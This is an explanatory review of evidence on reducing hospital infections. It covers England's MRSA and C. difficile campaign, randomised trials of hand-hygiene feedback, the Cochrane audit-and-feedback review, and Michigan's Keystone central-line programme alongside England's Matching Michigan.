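England had been counting MRSA for years before the campaign. Stephanie Dancer, a consultant microbiologist who criticised the evaluation in a response published by the BMJ, cites government figures for each trust from a mandatory scheme, going back to April 2001. More than three years later, reported levels were still high enough to worry the public and the government. Mandatory counting had evidently not solved the problem, although nobody knows how high the rates would have been without it.

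The government then increased the pressure on hospitals in three ways. It set each acute hospital a target of halving its MRSA bloodstream infections over the three years to 2008. From April 2006, the Department of Health sent hospitals improvement teams, which helped staff adopt recommended practices and made sure that the chief executive took ultimate responsibility for infections. In October 2006, Parliament passed the Health Act, which gave trusts legal duties that included providing adequate hand-washing facilities and running a continuing programme of hand-hygiene audits.

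Stone and colleagues estimated that the Act was associated with a 14% lower rate of MRSA (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.98) and a 25% lower rate of *C. difficile* (0.75, 0.67 to 0.84). This evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest, because the Act applied to every hospital from the same date and the estimates could include the effects of other national changes at about that time.

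Hospitals were visited at different times, which allows a better comparison. From the second quarter after a visit, MRSA was 9% lower than it had been well before the visit (0.91, 0.83 to 0.99), and *C. difficile* was 20% lower (0.80, 0.71 to 0.90). The Department had chosen 103 hospitals because their infections were high or rising or because they were likely to miss the target, and another 50 asked for a visit. Regression to the mean could therefore explain some of the improvement, but this effect usually appears at once, and MRSA showed no clear fall in the quarter of the visit or the next one. A delayed fall fits better with hospitals gradually changing how they worked.

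The visits had no measurable effect on purchases of soap or hand rub. If they reduced infections, they probably did so through something other than hand cleaning, such as better catheter care or closer attention from managers.

For MRSA, multiplying the generous estimate for hand rub by the estimates for the Act and the visits gives 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.91 ≈ 0.62, a fall of about 38%. This assumes every hospital had a visit, which is not quite true. Reaching the observed rate would take a further fall of about 22%, and the target may account for some of that. Stone and colleagues found no association between the target's announcement and infection rates, but the effect of a target that applies to every hospital from the same day is very hard to distinguish from a national trend.

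Dancer proposes other causes. Hospitals were increasingly screening patients for MRSA, and a positive result led to isolation, antiseptic treatment and a review of the patient's antibiotics and catheters. In 2007 and 2008 the government also required hospitals to carry out a "deep clean". For *C. difficile*, she points to restrictions on antibiotics. One Scottish hospital cut its use of the antibiotic ceftriaxone by more than 95% over two years, and hospital-acquired *C. difficile* fell by 77%.

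Stone and colleagues had no data on antibiotics, and they acknowledge that such data might have changed their results. They included each trust's use of mupirocin, an ointment that clears MRSA from carriers, as a rough indicator of screening and treatment, and found no association with infections. They also wrote that the campaign was not the sole cause of the decline, so Dancer's response overstates their conclusion when it objects to treating the campaign as the sole cause.

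### Why infections with the non-resistant strain did not fall

MRSA and MSSA spread on hands in the same way, and alcohol rub should work equally well against both, so MSSA can serve as a rough comparison group within the same hospitals. The MSSA rate rose from 2.67 to a peak of 3.23 per 10,000 bed-days and ended at 3.0. It should have fallen if cleaner hands had been the main cause of the fall in MRSA.

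Stone and colleagues give two reasons why hand hygiene might still have worked. Patients with MSSA more often infect themselves with bacteria they already carry, and staff can do little to prevent that by cleaning their hands. The national MSSA figures also included infections caught outside hospital, which were increasing, whereas the MRSA figures covered only hospital-acquired cases.

Later data make it possible to check how much a rise outside hospital could have hidden. In 2011–12, the first full year in which England recorded the difference, about a third of MSSA bloodstream infections began in hospital. Suppose that the share was the same in 2004. For the total to have risen as it did, cases from outside hospital would need to have increased by about

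- 19% if hospital cases did not change
- 29% if hospital cases fell by 20%, the most generous estimate for rub
- 44% if hospital cases halved, as MRSA did.

MSSA cases from outside hospital rose by 30% between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so an increase of 29% in four years is quite possible. The MSSA figures are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from hand rub, but much harder to reconcile with cleaner hands having halved both MRSA and MSSA infections.

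More recent figures also suggest that hospitals' success was specific to MRSA. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Annual epidemiological commentary* reports that hospital-onset MRSA fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per 100,000 bed-days between 2011–12 and 2018–19, while hospital-onset MSSA rose from 8.2 to 9.6. Hospitals had to count both by then, so counting cannot explain why only MRSA fell.

During the campaign, the national scheme collected figures for MSSA, but hospitals had no target for it and did not generally screen for it. The infections that fell were those the government had targeted, which fits Dancer's view that targeted measures reduced MRSA but not MSSA. The halving of MRSA is therefore a poor guide to infections in general. By 2007–08 MRSA made up about 40% of *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections in England, so most of these infections had no target.

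### English infections since 2008

MRSA bloodstream infections continued to fall after the evaluation ended. UKHSA records 4,451 in 2007–08 and 1,116 four years later, a fall of 75%. It credits a series of policies, including Cleanyourhands, the Health Act and another act in 2008, but doesn't estimate their separate effects. Hospital stays were also getting shorter, which gave patients less time to acquire an infection.

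The table combines UKHSA's annual figures, which run from April to March, with monthly counts from its dashboard, *Healthcare-associated infections (HCAI)*, for the 12 months to September 2026. All figures except those for hospital-onset MRSA include infections that began outside hospital.

| | MRSA | Hospital-onset MRSA | MSSA | *C. difficile* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 4,451 | not collected | not collected | 55,498 |
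| 2011–12 | 1,116 | 473 | 8,767 | 18,022 |
| 2018–19 | 807 | 271 | 12,106 | 12,273 |
| 2021–22 | 675 | 233 | 12,312 | 14,277 |
| 2024–25 | 1,064 | 367 | 13,799 | 18,970 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 1,131 | 370 | 14,069 | 17,223 |

Hospitals may have reduced MRSA partly by preventing infections from catheters and other lines. Among cases with a recorded source, the share from lines fell from 26% in 2007–08 to 12% in 2014–15. UKHSA suggests that staff became more aware of this risk, that hospitals adopted sets of recommended practices for lines, or that they treated more carriers. English intensive care units also had a separate programme for central lines. However, hospitals recorded the source voluntarily, and did so for only about a third of cases by 2014–15.

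MRSA cases have risen by more than half since 2021–22, even though hospitals have continued to report every case. More testing explains little of the rise. Hospitals took about 7% more blood cultures per head of population in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, while MRSA cases rose by 31%. Most cases now begin outside hospital, where ward audits and bedside hand rub have little effect, but hospital-onset cases have also increased.

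Small monthly numbers can give the wrong impression of the trend. In *Gram-negative, MRSA, MSSA bacteraemia and C. difficile infections* (2026), UKHSA reported 88 cases of MRSA in July 2026, 29% fewer than in July 2025, and advised caution when comparing single months. There were 112 cases in August, and the total for the 12 months to September was 6% higher than in 2024–25.

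## Randomised trials of feedback on hand hygiene

Wards in the Cleanyourhands campaign ordinarily received an audit with feedback at least once every six months. *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)* (Fuller, Michie and colleagues, 2012) tested more intensive feedback on such wards, so it measured how much frequent, personal feedback adds to occasional feedback.

### The Feedback Intervention Trial

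The trial covered 16 intensive care units and 44 elderly-care or general medical wards in 16 hospitals in England and Wales. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which the hospitals were due to start the programme in random order, the first two in July 2007 and the last two in April 2008. All the study wards in a hospital had the same start date.

A junior sister or infection-control nurse acted as coordinator on each ward, after training that usually took 60 to 90 minutes. Coordinators repeated a four-week cycle that required about 20 minutes of observation in each of the first three weeks.

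1. In week 1, the coordinator discreetly watches one nurse or healthcare assistant and gives them the result immediately. If the person missed an opportunity to clean their hands, the coordinator helps them write a plan. For example, someone who forgot after touching equipment might plan to use hand rub even when they have not touched the patient. A perfect score earns praise and a certificate for the person's annual appraisal.
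2. In week 2, the coordinator does the same with a doctor or another member of staff who is not a nurse.
3. In week 3, the coordinator watches everyone who enters one area of the ward, without commenting at the time.
4. In week 4, the coordinator presents the group's result at a ward meeting, and staff agree a plan for the ward. One ward where student nurses had done badly decided to take new students through hand hygiene when they arrived.

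Separate observers measured the results by covertly watching each ward for an hour every six weeks, without knowing which hospitals had started the intervention. This made it harder for the observers' expectations to influence the scores, or for staff to improve their behaviour only when they were being watched.

Fuller and colleagues first analysed the trial by intention to treat, counting every ward as treated from its hospital's start date, even if its staff never ran the cycle. In intensive care, the odds of clean hands were 1.44 times as high after the start date as before (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.76). On elderly-care wards the ratio was 1.06 (0.87 to 1.27), so there was no clear effect.

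Odds are the number of opportunities taken divided by the number missed. If compliance would otherwise be 50%, the odds are 1, and multiplying by 1.44 gives

1.44 ÷ (1 + 1.44) = 59%.

If compliance would otherwise be 70%, the odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying these odds by 1.44 gives 3.36, or 77% compliance. The programme raised compliance by 7 to 9 percentage points in intensive care and by about 1 point on elderly-care wards.

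Only 33 of the 60 wards ever ran the cycle, and they began five months late on average. Eleven wards never sent anyone to the training. Coordinators were supposed to return a form for every session, but the researchers received only 974 of the 4,968 they expected (19.6%). The intention-to-treat result is therefore a fair estimate of the effect when a health service offers such a programme to busy hospitals, but it probably understates the effect on a ward that runs the cycle every week.

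### Why the larger figures are weaker evidence

Fuller and colleagues also did a per-protocol analysis, which included only the 33 wards that ran the cycle. The odds ratios were 2.09 in intensive care and 1.67 on elderly-care wards. The table shows the compliance each ratio implies for a ward where compliance would otherwise be 50%.

| | Intensive care | Elderly care |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital's start date | 50% | 50% |
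| After the start date, before the ward ran the cycle | 63% (odds ratio 1.70) | 58% (1.39) |
| After the ward began the cycle | 68% (2.09) | 63% (1.67) |

In intensive care, 13 of the 18 points had appeared before the coordinator observed anyone, and on elderly-care wards 8 of the 13 had. Staff may have begun to improve once they knew their turn had come. Or the wards that managed to start may have been better run and would have done better anyway, as with the French departments that followed the SHEWHART programme most closely. Wards that ran the cycle and wards that did not had similar compliance before the trial, so any advantage was not in their starting scores.

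The results by number of forms are similarly hard to interpret. In intensive care, the odds ratio was 1.83 in months when a ward returned no forms and 2.71 in months when it returned four or more. More feedback may have improved hand hygiene, or nurses may have had time for both forms and hand rub in well-staffed months. On elderly-care wards, the number of forms made no difference.

### Feedback slowed a decline

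Compliance fell during the trial. In intensive care it started at 63%, and Fuller and colleagues estimate that by the end it was 61% with the programme and would have been 52% without it. A hospital that looked only at its own scores would have concluded that the feedback had achieved nothing. Fuller and colleagues suggest that compliance fell because the national campaign was wearing off, coordinators needed retraining, or pressure on the health service had grown.

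The 52% is an estimate, because by then every hospital had passed its start date. Dividing the odds at 61% (1.56) by the programme's average effect (1.44) gives odds of 1.08, or 52%. The trial had only nine months in which it could compare hospitals past their start date with hospitals still waiting, and wards took an average of five months to begin the cycle. Fuller and colleagues describe the improvement as sustained, but for 2009 this conclusion depends on their statistical model of the decline.

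Purchases partly support the observations. Intensive care units bought 31% more soap after their start date, but purchases of alcohol rub, which the campaign had put at every bedside, did not clearly increase. Many wards had no usable purchasing records, so neither result is strong.

### The Geneva trial

*Enhanced performance feedback and patient participation to improve hand hygiene compliance* (Stewardson, Sax and Gayet-Ageron, 2016) reports a trial of enhanced personal feedback at the University of Geneva Hospitals, which had been promoting hand rub since the 1990s. The trial randomly assigned 67 wards to three groups. The first continued with the hospital's usual promotion, which included posters, compulsory training and occasional informal comments from auditors. The second also received the enhanced feedback. The third received the feedback and gave patients a brochure that asked them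 to remind staff to clean their hands.

Under enhanced feedback, an infection-control nurse watched a worker for 20 minutes and then handed them a card. The card listed the number of hand-hygiene opportunities, the number taken, the percentage, and the moments where the worker should improve. Every quarter the ward also received a poster showing its score out of ten, its trend, and the averages for its department and the whole hospital. The poster had a blank space for the team to set its next target.

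| | Baseline (April 2009 to June 2010) | Programme (July 2010 to June 2012) | Gain over control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual promotion | 66% | 73% | |
| Enhanced feedback | 65% | 75% | 3 (0 to 7) |
| Feedback and patient participation | 66% | 77% | 4 (1 to 8) |

Compliance on the feedback wards rose by 10 percentage points, but it also rose by 7 points on the control wards in the same period. Without a control group, the whole 10-point rise would have looked like an effect of feedback. An interim report, *Patient participation and performance feedback to improve hand hygiene adherence* (Stewardson, Gayet-Ageron and Touveneau, 2013), had suggested that the combined programme might improve on standard promotion. The final paper concluded that neither programme had a clinically significant effect.

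### Contamination between wards

Stewardson and colleagues suggest that the control wards may have improved through contamination, meaning that they picked up part of the treatment. A doctor who receives a card on one ward may clean their hands more often on the next. Nurses talk to colleagues on other wards, and managers who see one ward's poster may ask about another's score. If this happened, the true effect of feedback was larger than 3 points. But the control wards may instead have improved because the hospital's usual promotion was having more effect each year, in which case 3 points is about right.

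Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising whole institutions. Fuller and colleagues randomised hospitals, and *Efficacy of the Web-Based Gamified Infection Control Training System on Practices*, a trial of staff training in Hong Kong, randomised care homes. But this leaves fewer units to compare, and institutions differ more from one another than wards in the same hospital do.

Many staff on the feedback wards in Geneva also seemed unaware of the intervention. In quarterly checks, 45% of those questioned said that their ward had none. The figure was 64% among doctors, although the researchers questioned only 36 of them. Doctors' compliance rose by 6 percentage points on feedback wards and by 10 on control wards.

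The most encouraging result was for hand hygiene before touching a patient, the moment when staff performed worst. Compliance rose from 51% to 65% on feedback wards and from 55% to 61% on control wards. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) and is one of many comparisons in the paper's appendix, so it could be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because the cards told staff which moments they were missing.

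### Diminishing returns

Geneva's staff already cleaned their hands at two out of three opportunities. The easiest improvements had probably come years earlier, from putting hand rub where people needed it. Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital*, found some support for this idea. They screened 3,639 studies and kept 41 that met minimum design standards, six of them randomised trials. Many of these tested WHO's standard strategy, which has five parts: better equipment, training, observation with feedback, reminders, and visible support from the institution. In two hospitals where compliance did not improve, all five parts had been in place before the study began.

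Hospitals that start with lower compliance sometimes gain much more. In a Dutch trial of 67 wards, compliance rose from 23% to 42% with the WHO strategy alone and from 20% to 53% when wards also received a programme that included goal setting. Luangasanatip and colleagues combined this trial with the Feedback Intervention Trial and estimated that adding goal setting multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.76). The two trials had very different results, so the average is a rough guide to either. Both groups in each trial received some feedback, so the comparison is mainly evidence about goals and plans.

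The study is a network meta-analysis, a method that can compare two programmes that nobody has tested against each other. If one study compares the WHO strategy with no promotion, and another compares an expanded strategy with no promotion, the difference between the two results gives an indirect comparison of the two strategies. The method added little here, because the estimated odds ratio for the expanded strategy over the WHO strategy was 1.82 with a range from 0.2 to 12.2, which is compatible with great harm or great benefit.

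Diminishing returns alone do not explain the results of two other trials. In 30 Canadian hospital units, compliance began at only 16%, yet education, feedback and reminders raised it by just 6.3 points more than in the control group. *A multimodal intervention to improve hand hygiene compliance in peripheral wards* (Aghdassi, Schröder and colleagues, 2020) randomised 20 wards at the Charité hospital in Berlin, most of which had never had their hand hygiene directly observed. The programme consisted of quarterly meetings about the ward's results, along with goals, teaching materials and extra dispensers. Compliance rose from 59% to 61% with the programme and from 59% to 60% without it.

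Aghdassi and colleagues emphasise a statistically significant improvement before aseptic procedures, such as putting in a catheter, where compliance on the intervention wards rose from 44% to 53%. Compliance on the control wards also rose, from 45% to 52%. That change was not statistically significant, but the two increases differ by less than 2 points. The wards had plenty of room to improve, so the more likely obstacle was how the programme was delivered. Aghdassi and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to introduce such a programme thoroughly on many wards at once.

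### Infections in the feedback trials

The Feedback Intervention Trial could not detect a change in infections. The researchers had planned to take anonymous swabs every quarter to see how many patients carried MRSA, but dropped the plan when only 12 wards in three hospitals agreed. They collected data on other infections, but the trial was too small to show a change in such rare events. At England's 2008 rate of about 0.9 MRSA bloodstream infections per 10,000 bed-days, a full 25-bed ward would average less than one a year.

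The Geneva trial also aimed to reduce infections, according to the title of its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of enhanced performance feedback and patient participation to improve hand hygiene*. The trial's appendix lists the organisms that caused primary bloodstream infections, which are those that did not spread from an infection elsewhere in the body. The wards with feedback alone had 81 of these infections in the 15-month baseline and 141 in the two-year programme, or about 5.4 and 5.9 a month. On the control wards, the monthly figure fell from 4.5 to 2.6. These counts are not adjusted for the number of patients or how ill they were, so they are not evidence that feedback did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit.

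In the Canadian trial, patients acquired MRSA at similar rates in both groups: 0.73 per 1,000 patient-days with the programme and 0.66 without. *Increased hand hygiene compliance in nursing homes after a multimodal intervention* reports a similar outcome from a Dutch trial. Compliance rose, but the researchers could not demonstrate a fall in infections.

The Berlin trial is the exception, with 84 bloodstream infections linked to intravenous catheters on wards with the programme and 123 on control wards. The rate was 39% lower on the programme wards after adjustment for patient-days. Hand hygiene is unlikely to explain the difference, since compliance hardly differed between the groups. The programme wards also received ten checklists on handling catheters and infusions, which might have prevented infections in other ways. However, the researchers did not count these infections before the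 trial, so the wards may have differed from the start. Their calculation also appears to treat infections as independent, which would overstate the precision of the result because patients on a ward share staff and germs.

### The Cochrane review of 292 trials

Hand hygiene is a small part of the research on audit and feedback. *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review from the international health research organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the most common subjects were prescribing and test ordering. The trials usually combined feedback with another intervention, most often education.

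Across the review's 177 trials with suitable data, the median gain from feedback was 2.7 percentage points and the mean was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The mean and median differ partly because a few programmes worked extremely well. Suppose that five trials find gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points. The median is the middle value, 3, and would stay the same if the best trial had found a gain of 50. The mean is 6.4 because the best trial raises it. The real results are similarly skewed. A quarter of them showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more.

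Cochrane also calculated the averages differently. For the mean, it gave more weight to trials with more information and accounted for some trials measuring several practices. The weights reflect that a thousand prescriptions by ten doctors contain less information than the same number by a thousand doctors, because each doctor has habits.

The median is more useful to a hospital that wants to know what a typical programme achieves, and the mean is more useful to a health service that plans many programmes and cares about their combined effect. The interval of 4.1 to 8.2 shows the uncertainty about the mean, and the effects of many individual programmes will fall outside it.

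The mean effect is an odds ratio of 1.47, almost the same as the 1.44 for intensive care in the Feedback Intervention Trial. The 3-point effect in the Geneva trial is close to the median. So neither hand-hygiene trial had an unusual result, and feedback on hand cleaning seems to work about as well as feedback on prescribing.

### Features of effective feedback

Cochrane compared trials whose feedback had a given feature with trials whose feedback lacked it, after allowing for starting performance and for other measures such as training. Larger effects went with:

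- data about the individual rather than the team
- comparison with the best-performing colleagues or with a benchmark
- a local champion whom the recipient already knew
- discussion, rather than only a lecture or a written report
- help with using the feedback
- a plan with specific advice on how to improve

Effects were also larger where performance was initially poor. Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no significant effect, perhaps because half of the recipients learn that they are already doing well. The Geneva posters used this kind of comparison. The English cycle had more of the useful features, including individual results and a plan.

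In 2014, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, had analysed 62 of the earlier trials and reached many of the same conclusions. They added that a target without a plan for reaching it did not seem to help much. Feedback from a supervisor or respected colleague appeared to work best. Feedback from an employer or regulator appeared to do very little, but only three of the 62 trials had tested it.

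The two analyses differ on whether repeating feedback helps. Ivers and colleagues found that feedback worked better when recipients got it more than once, and criticised researchers for still testing single reports. The newer Cochrane review found smaller effects when feedback was repeated, which the reviewers had not expected.

Repeated feedback may go with small effects for reasons other than the repetition. Researchers choose how often to give feedback, and they may choose monthly reports for stubborn habits and a single report for easy ones. The effects of repeated feedback would then look small even if each extra report helped. Trials with repeated feedback may also last longer, which gives an early improvement time to fade before the final measurement. Or repetition may be the cause, because staff stop reading a report that comes every month. Trials that randomly assign some recipients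 to one report and others to several could test whether repetition weakens feedback. Differences between trials could likewise explain the results for every other feature on the list, although Cochrane also found direct comparisons that favour showing people how their peers perform and pointing them to the most important problems.

The median improvement reported in successive Cochrane reviews has fallen from 7 points in 2003 to 5 in 2006, 4 in 2012 and now 2.7. This does not necessarily mean that feedback has become less effective. The 2012 figure came from each trial's main outcome, and researchers are likely to choose the outcome they most expect to change. The new review includes every practice that the feedback targeted. Usual care may also have improved, as it did on Geneva's control wards.

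### Evidence since 2020

Cochrane's analysis includes trials up to June 2020. More recent reviews of feedback to family doctors have reached similar conclusions. Verbakel, Verheij and colleagues searched for trials up to May 2024 and found 56 on antibiotic prescribing. In *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, they report that feedback reduced the volume of antibiotic prescriptions by 11% and unnecessary prescriptions by 23%, with large differences between trials.

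*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback that aimed to reduce care of little value to patients. The odds of such care were 18% lower with feedback (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). The prediction interval, the range in which the odds ratio for a new programme would probably fall, was 0.48 to 1.40, so feedback that helps on average could still fail to reduce such care, or even increase it, in a particular place.

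Three studies of hand hygiene from 2026 report very different gains, and none of them had a control group. *Improving Hand Hygiene Compliance in a Resource-Limited ICU* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 63% to 82% within four weeks. *Impact of a multimodal hand hygiene intervention on methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus carriage*, a Libyan study, reports a rise from 43% to 71%. In *Impact of WHO multimodal strategy on hand hygiene in a Tunisian hospital*, compliance rose only from 20% to 24%. The large gains may be real, since equipment and training can achieve a lot where hospitals have had little of either. But nobody knows how much compliance would have changed without the programmes, or how long the gains will last.

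Researchers still disagree with regulators and watchdogs about how hospitals should use audits. American hospitals that want to meet the standards of the Leapfrog Group, a watchdog, must observe a set number of hand-hygiene opportunities in each unit every month and give staff the results. *Auditor perspectives on barriers to achieving healthcare worker hand hygiene compliance goals* notes that some studies found no significant improvement from immediate feedback, and that American professional societies advise against using open observation to calculate compliance rates in most settings. Allegranzi and colleagues list the role of systematic monitoring and feedback among the open research questions.

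## Central-line infections in Michigan and the attempt to repeat the result in England

The hand-hygiene trials raised compliance by a few percentage points and rarely showed any change in infections. A programme in Michigan targeted only central-line infections in intensive care, and reported that the rate fell by two-thirds within 18 months. England then ran a programme to match that result. English units ended with almost the same rate as Michigan's, but they would probably have reached it without the programme.

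### The Keystone project

In October 2003 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association launched the Keystone project and invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report results from 103 units, which had 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. The project promoted five practices that CDC already recommended:

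- washing hands
- using full barriers, such as a gown, mask and large sterile drape, when putting in a catheter
- cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoiding the large vein in the groin where possible
- removing catheters that patients no longer need

Most of the work went into getting staff to follow these practices every time. Each unit kept the necessary supplies on one cart. Staff used a checklist when a doctor put in a catheter and, except in emergencies, stopped any doctor who skipped a step. On daily rounds, the team discussed whether each catheter could come out. The hospital's infection-control staff counted infections, and the unit's team received the number every month and the rate every quarter.

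Units also started a daily sheet of goals for each patient and a wider safety programme, which aimed to change how staff dealt with risks and mistakes. At least one doctor and one nurse led the work in each unit. They joined a conference call every two weeks and met the other teams twice a year.

The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives and asked them to stock chlorhexidine. At the launch, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 43 had it in their central-line carts. As in Geneva, part of the change was in equipment. Feedback was one of many components, and Pronovost and colleagues did not test the components separately or observe how often staff followed the five practices.

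### Infection rates over three years

*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed the units for another 18 months. The table gives infections per 1,000 catheter-days. The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for hospital type and size.

| Time since the unit adopted the practices | Units reporting | Median rate | Mean rate | Modelled rate relative to baseline |
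|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1 |
| 0–3 months | 95 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 16–18 months | 95 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 34–36 months | 85 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.34 |

The 66% fall comes from the 2006 paper, in which the modelled infection rate at 16 to 18 months was 0.34 times the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50). Only 70 units had reported data for those months by then. The later paper, with data from 95 units, estimated a 62% fall for the same months.

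The mean fell by much more, dropping 82% from 7.7 to 1.4 in the 2006 paper. The mean gives every unit equal weight, however few catheters the unit uses, so a unit with one infection in 20 catheter-days counts as a rate of 50. At baseline the standard deviation across units was 28.9, almost four times the mean. A single unit with a rate of about 215 could produce that spread, in which case the other 54 would average about 4.

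The total number of infections also suggests a lower starting point. The units had reported 695 infections a year before the project, and during the first 18 months of follow-up they recorded catheter-days at a rate of about 200,000 a year. If catheter use had been similar earlier, the overall rate was

695 ÷ 200,000 × 1,000 ≈ 3.5 per 1,000 catheter-days,

less than half of 7.7.

The median can be zero even when every unit still has infections from time to time. A typical unit had about 450 catheter-days a quarter. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.63 infections a quarter and, by chance, have none in about 53% of quarters (e^−0.63). More than half of the units would then report zero in any given quarter, making the median zero.

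### How much of the fall Keystone caused

Keystone had no control group. Every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date, so the researchers could not randomise. Forty-eight of the 103 units also had no baseline data, mostly because they had adopted the practices straight away. The missing data probably did not create the result, because infection rates fell even more in the 53 units with complete data.

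A long-term decline in infections, independent of the programme, is harder to dismiss as an explanation. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 20 years of American data in which central-line infections fell steeply from 1990 onwards. Pronovost and colleagues reply that no similarly large fall occurred outside Michigan during the study. The modelled rate in Michigan was also already about a third below baseline in the first three months after units adopted the practices, which is fast for a long-term trend and so supports their reply.

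Two later studies had comparison groups. One, which Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe, compared deaths in 95 Keystone hospitals with deaths in 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

The other is a randomised trial outside Michigan, which Marsteller, Sexton and Hsu (2012) report in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line–associated bloodstream infections*. One group of units started the programme while the other waited. Infections fell sharply in each group after it started, and the rates stayed low. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, hospitals with the programme improved by more than the background trend. The trial is the best evidence that the Keystone approach prevents infections, but it tested the whole package, so it cannot show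 how much of the benefit came from telling units their rates.

The three-year results have a similar limitation, because units kept receiving their infection rates throughout. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the improvement would have lasted without that feedback. Staff attributed the lasting improvement partly to continued feedback of data they trusted, and also to support from senior managers and a belief that the infections were preventable. An insurer also paid hospitals, at first for submitting data and later for meeting targets. Thirteen units left after the first phase because the hospital association would have charged them a fee, but their infection rates had been similar to those of the units that stayed.

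### Matching Michigan

The National Patient Safety Agency, which had also run Cleanyourhands, ran Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units took part, almost all of those in England. They joined in four successive groups, in an order that was not random. The first group was a pilot in the north-east, the next two covered the south and the rest of the north, and the last consisted of units that could not join earlier.

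Each group had two training events. The first covered how to define and count infections, and units then began submitting monthly data through a website where they could compare themselves with others. The second event, held some months later when each unit had a baseline, covered the catheter practices and the safety programme.

In adult units the rate fell 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last. The rate in children's units fell from 5.65 to 2.89, but there were few such units and the change could have been due to chance. A researcher doing a simple before-and-after study of the adult units would have concluded that England had repeated Michigan's success.

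English units may have started with about as much room to improve as Michigan's. Dixon-Woods and colleagues infer from England's lower starting rate, 3.7 against Michigan's 7.7, that English units had already made much of the available progress, but the two figures are probably not comparable. The English rate appears to divide all infections by all catheter-days, and a similar calculation for Michigan gives about 3.5.

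### Two signs of a secular trend

As in Germany's neonatal units, the groups that joined later started with lower rates. Each group's first reported rate was close to the level the previous group had reached after training. If the training had caused the fall, each group should have started at around 3.7. The decline also did not speed up after the second event.

The late groups' low starting rates are also evidence about feedback. Units did not receive infection rates from the programme until they joined, so any improvement they had made before then cannot have been a response to those rates.

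The second sign comes from infections that patients already had when they arrived in intensive care. The programme did not target these infections, but they fell in parallel. Of the 1,092 infections that units reported, 884 (81%) began in intensive care. If only those had fallen by 60%, their share of the total would have dropped from 81% to about 63%:

(81 × 0.4) ÷ (81 × 0.4 + 19) ≈ 0.63.

The share stayed about the same throughout, so something was probably reducing central-line infections across whole hospitals. Possible causes included the Department of Health's promotion of almost the same catheter practices since 2007 and the pressure on hospitals to reduce MRSA that followed the national target.

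Neither sign proves that the programme had no effect. Its materials were on a public website from the start, and Keystone was already well known, so units waiting to join may have adopted the practices early, perhaps to avoid reporting a high rate when their turn came. The programme would then have prevented infections in those units, but a comparison between groups would not have shown this benefit. Other wards could have benefited too, for example if a hospital changed its standard catheter kit.

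The groups also came from different regions and may have had different rates all along. The adult starting rate of 3.7 comes from only 15 units. Nobody counted catheter-days on other wards, so the number of infections acquired before intensive care could have fallen because those wards were using fewer catheters.

A change in testing could explain both signs without any fall in infection. Units can only count an infection if a doctor orders a blood culture, a test that looks for microbes in the blood. Doctors who believe their hospital has dealt with central-line infections may order fewer cultures when a patient has a fever, and recorded infections would then fall in every group and on every ward. In a sample of 17 units, culture rates varied eightfold, from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient-days. The sample covered only three months, so it cannot show whether testing declined during the programme.

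### How English units counted infections

In Michigan, infection-control staff independent of the intensive care unit supplied the counts, but English units chose their own method. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) describes a study published in 2012 in which researchers watched how units collected the data. The units used three distinct systems, and doctors in the unit usually decided which infections to report.

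The programme gave every unit the same two definitions. A catheter-associated infection required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the catheter was the source. A catheter-related infection required two samples, one from the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body, that grew the same microbe. The second definition gives stronger evidence that the catheter was the source, but many laboratories were not equipped for it, so most reported infections relied on a doctor's judgement. Doctors also applied the same definition to different evidence, because they differed in how many samples they sent, whether they routinely tested catheter tips, and how readily they started treatment.

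Units also disagreed about which patients to count. Some left out patients who had a catheter for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several catheters after complex operations. Such choices can change a rate considerably. For example, a unit with 3 infections in 1,500 catheter-days would have a rate of 2.0 per 1,000. Leaving out 500 low-risk catheter-days with no infections would raise the rate to 3.0, while leaving out one complex patient with an infection and 20 catheter-days would lower it to about 1.35.

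Dixon-Woods found little or no deliberate manipulation. Most of the variation had mundane causes, such as difficulty setting up a system or deciding where an infection had come from. A unit that always counts the same way can still compare its rate with its own past rates, but its rate can't reliably be compared with those of other units.

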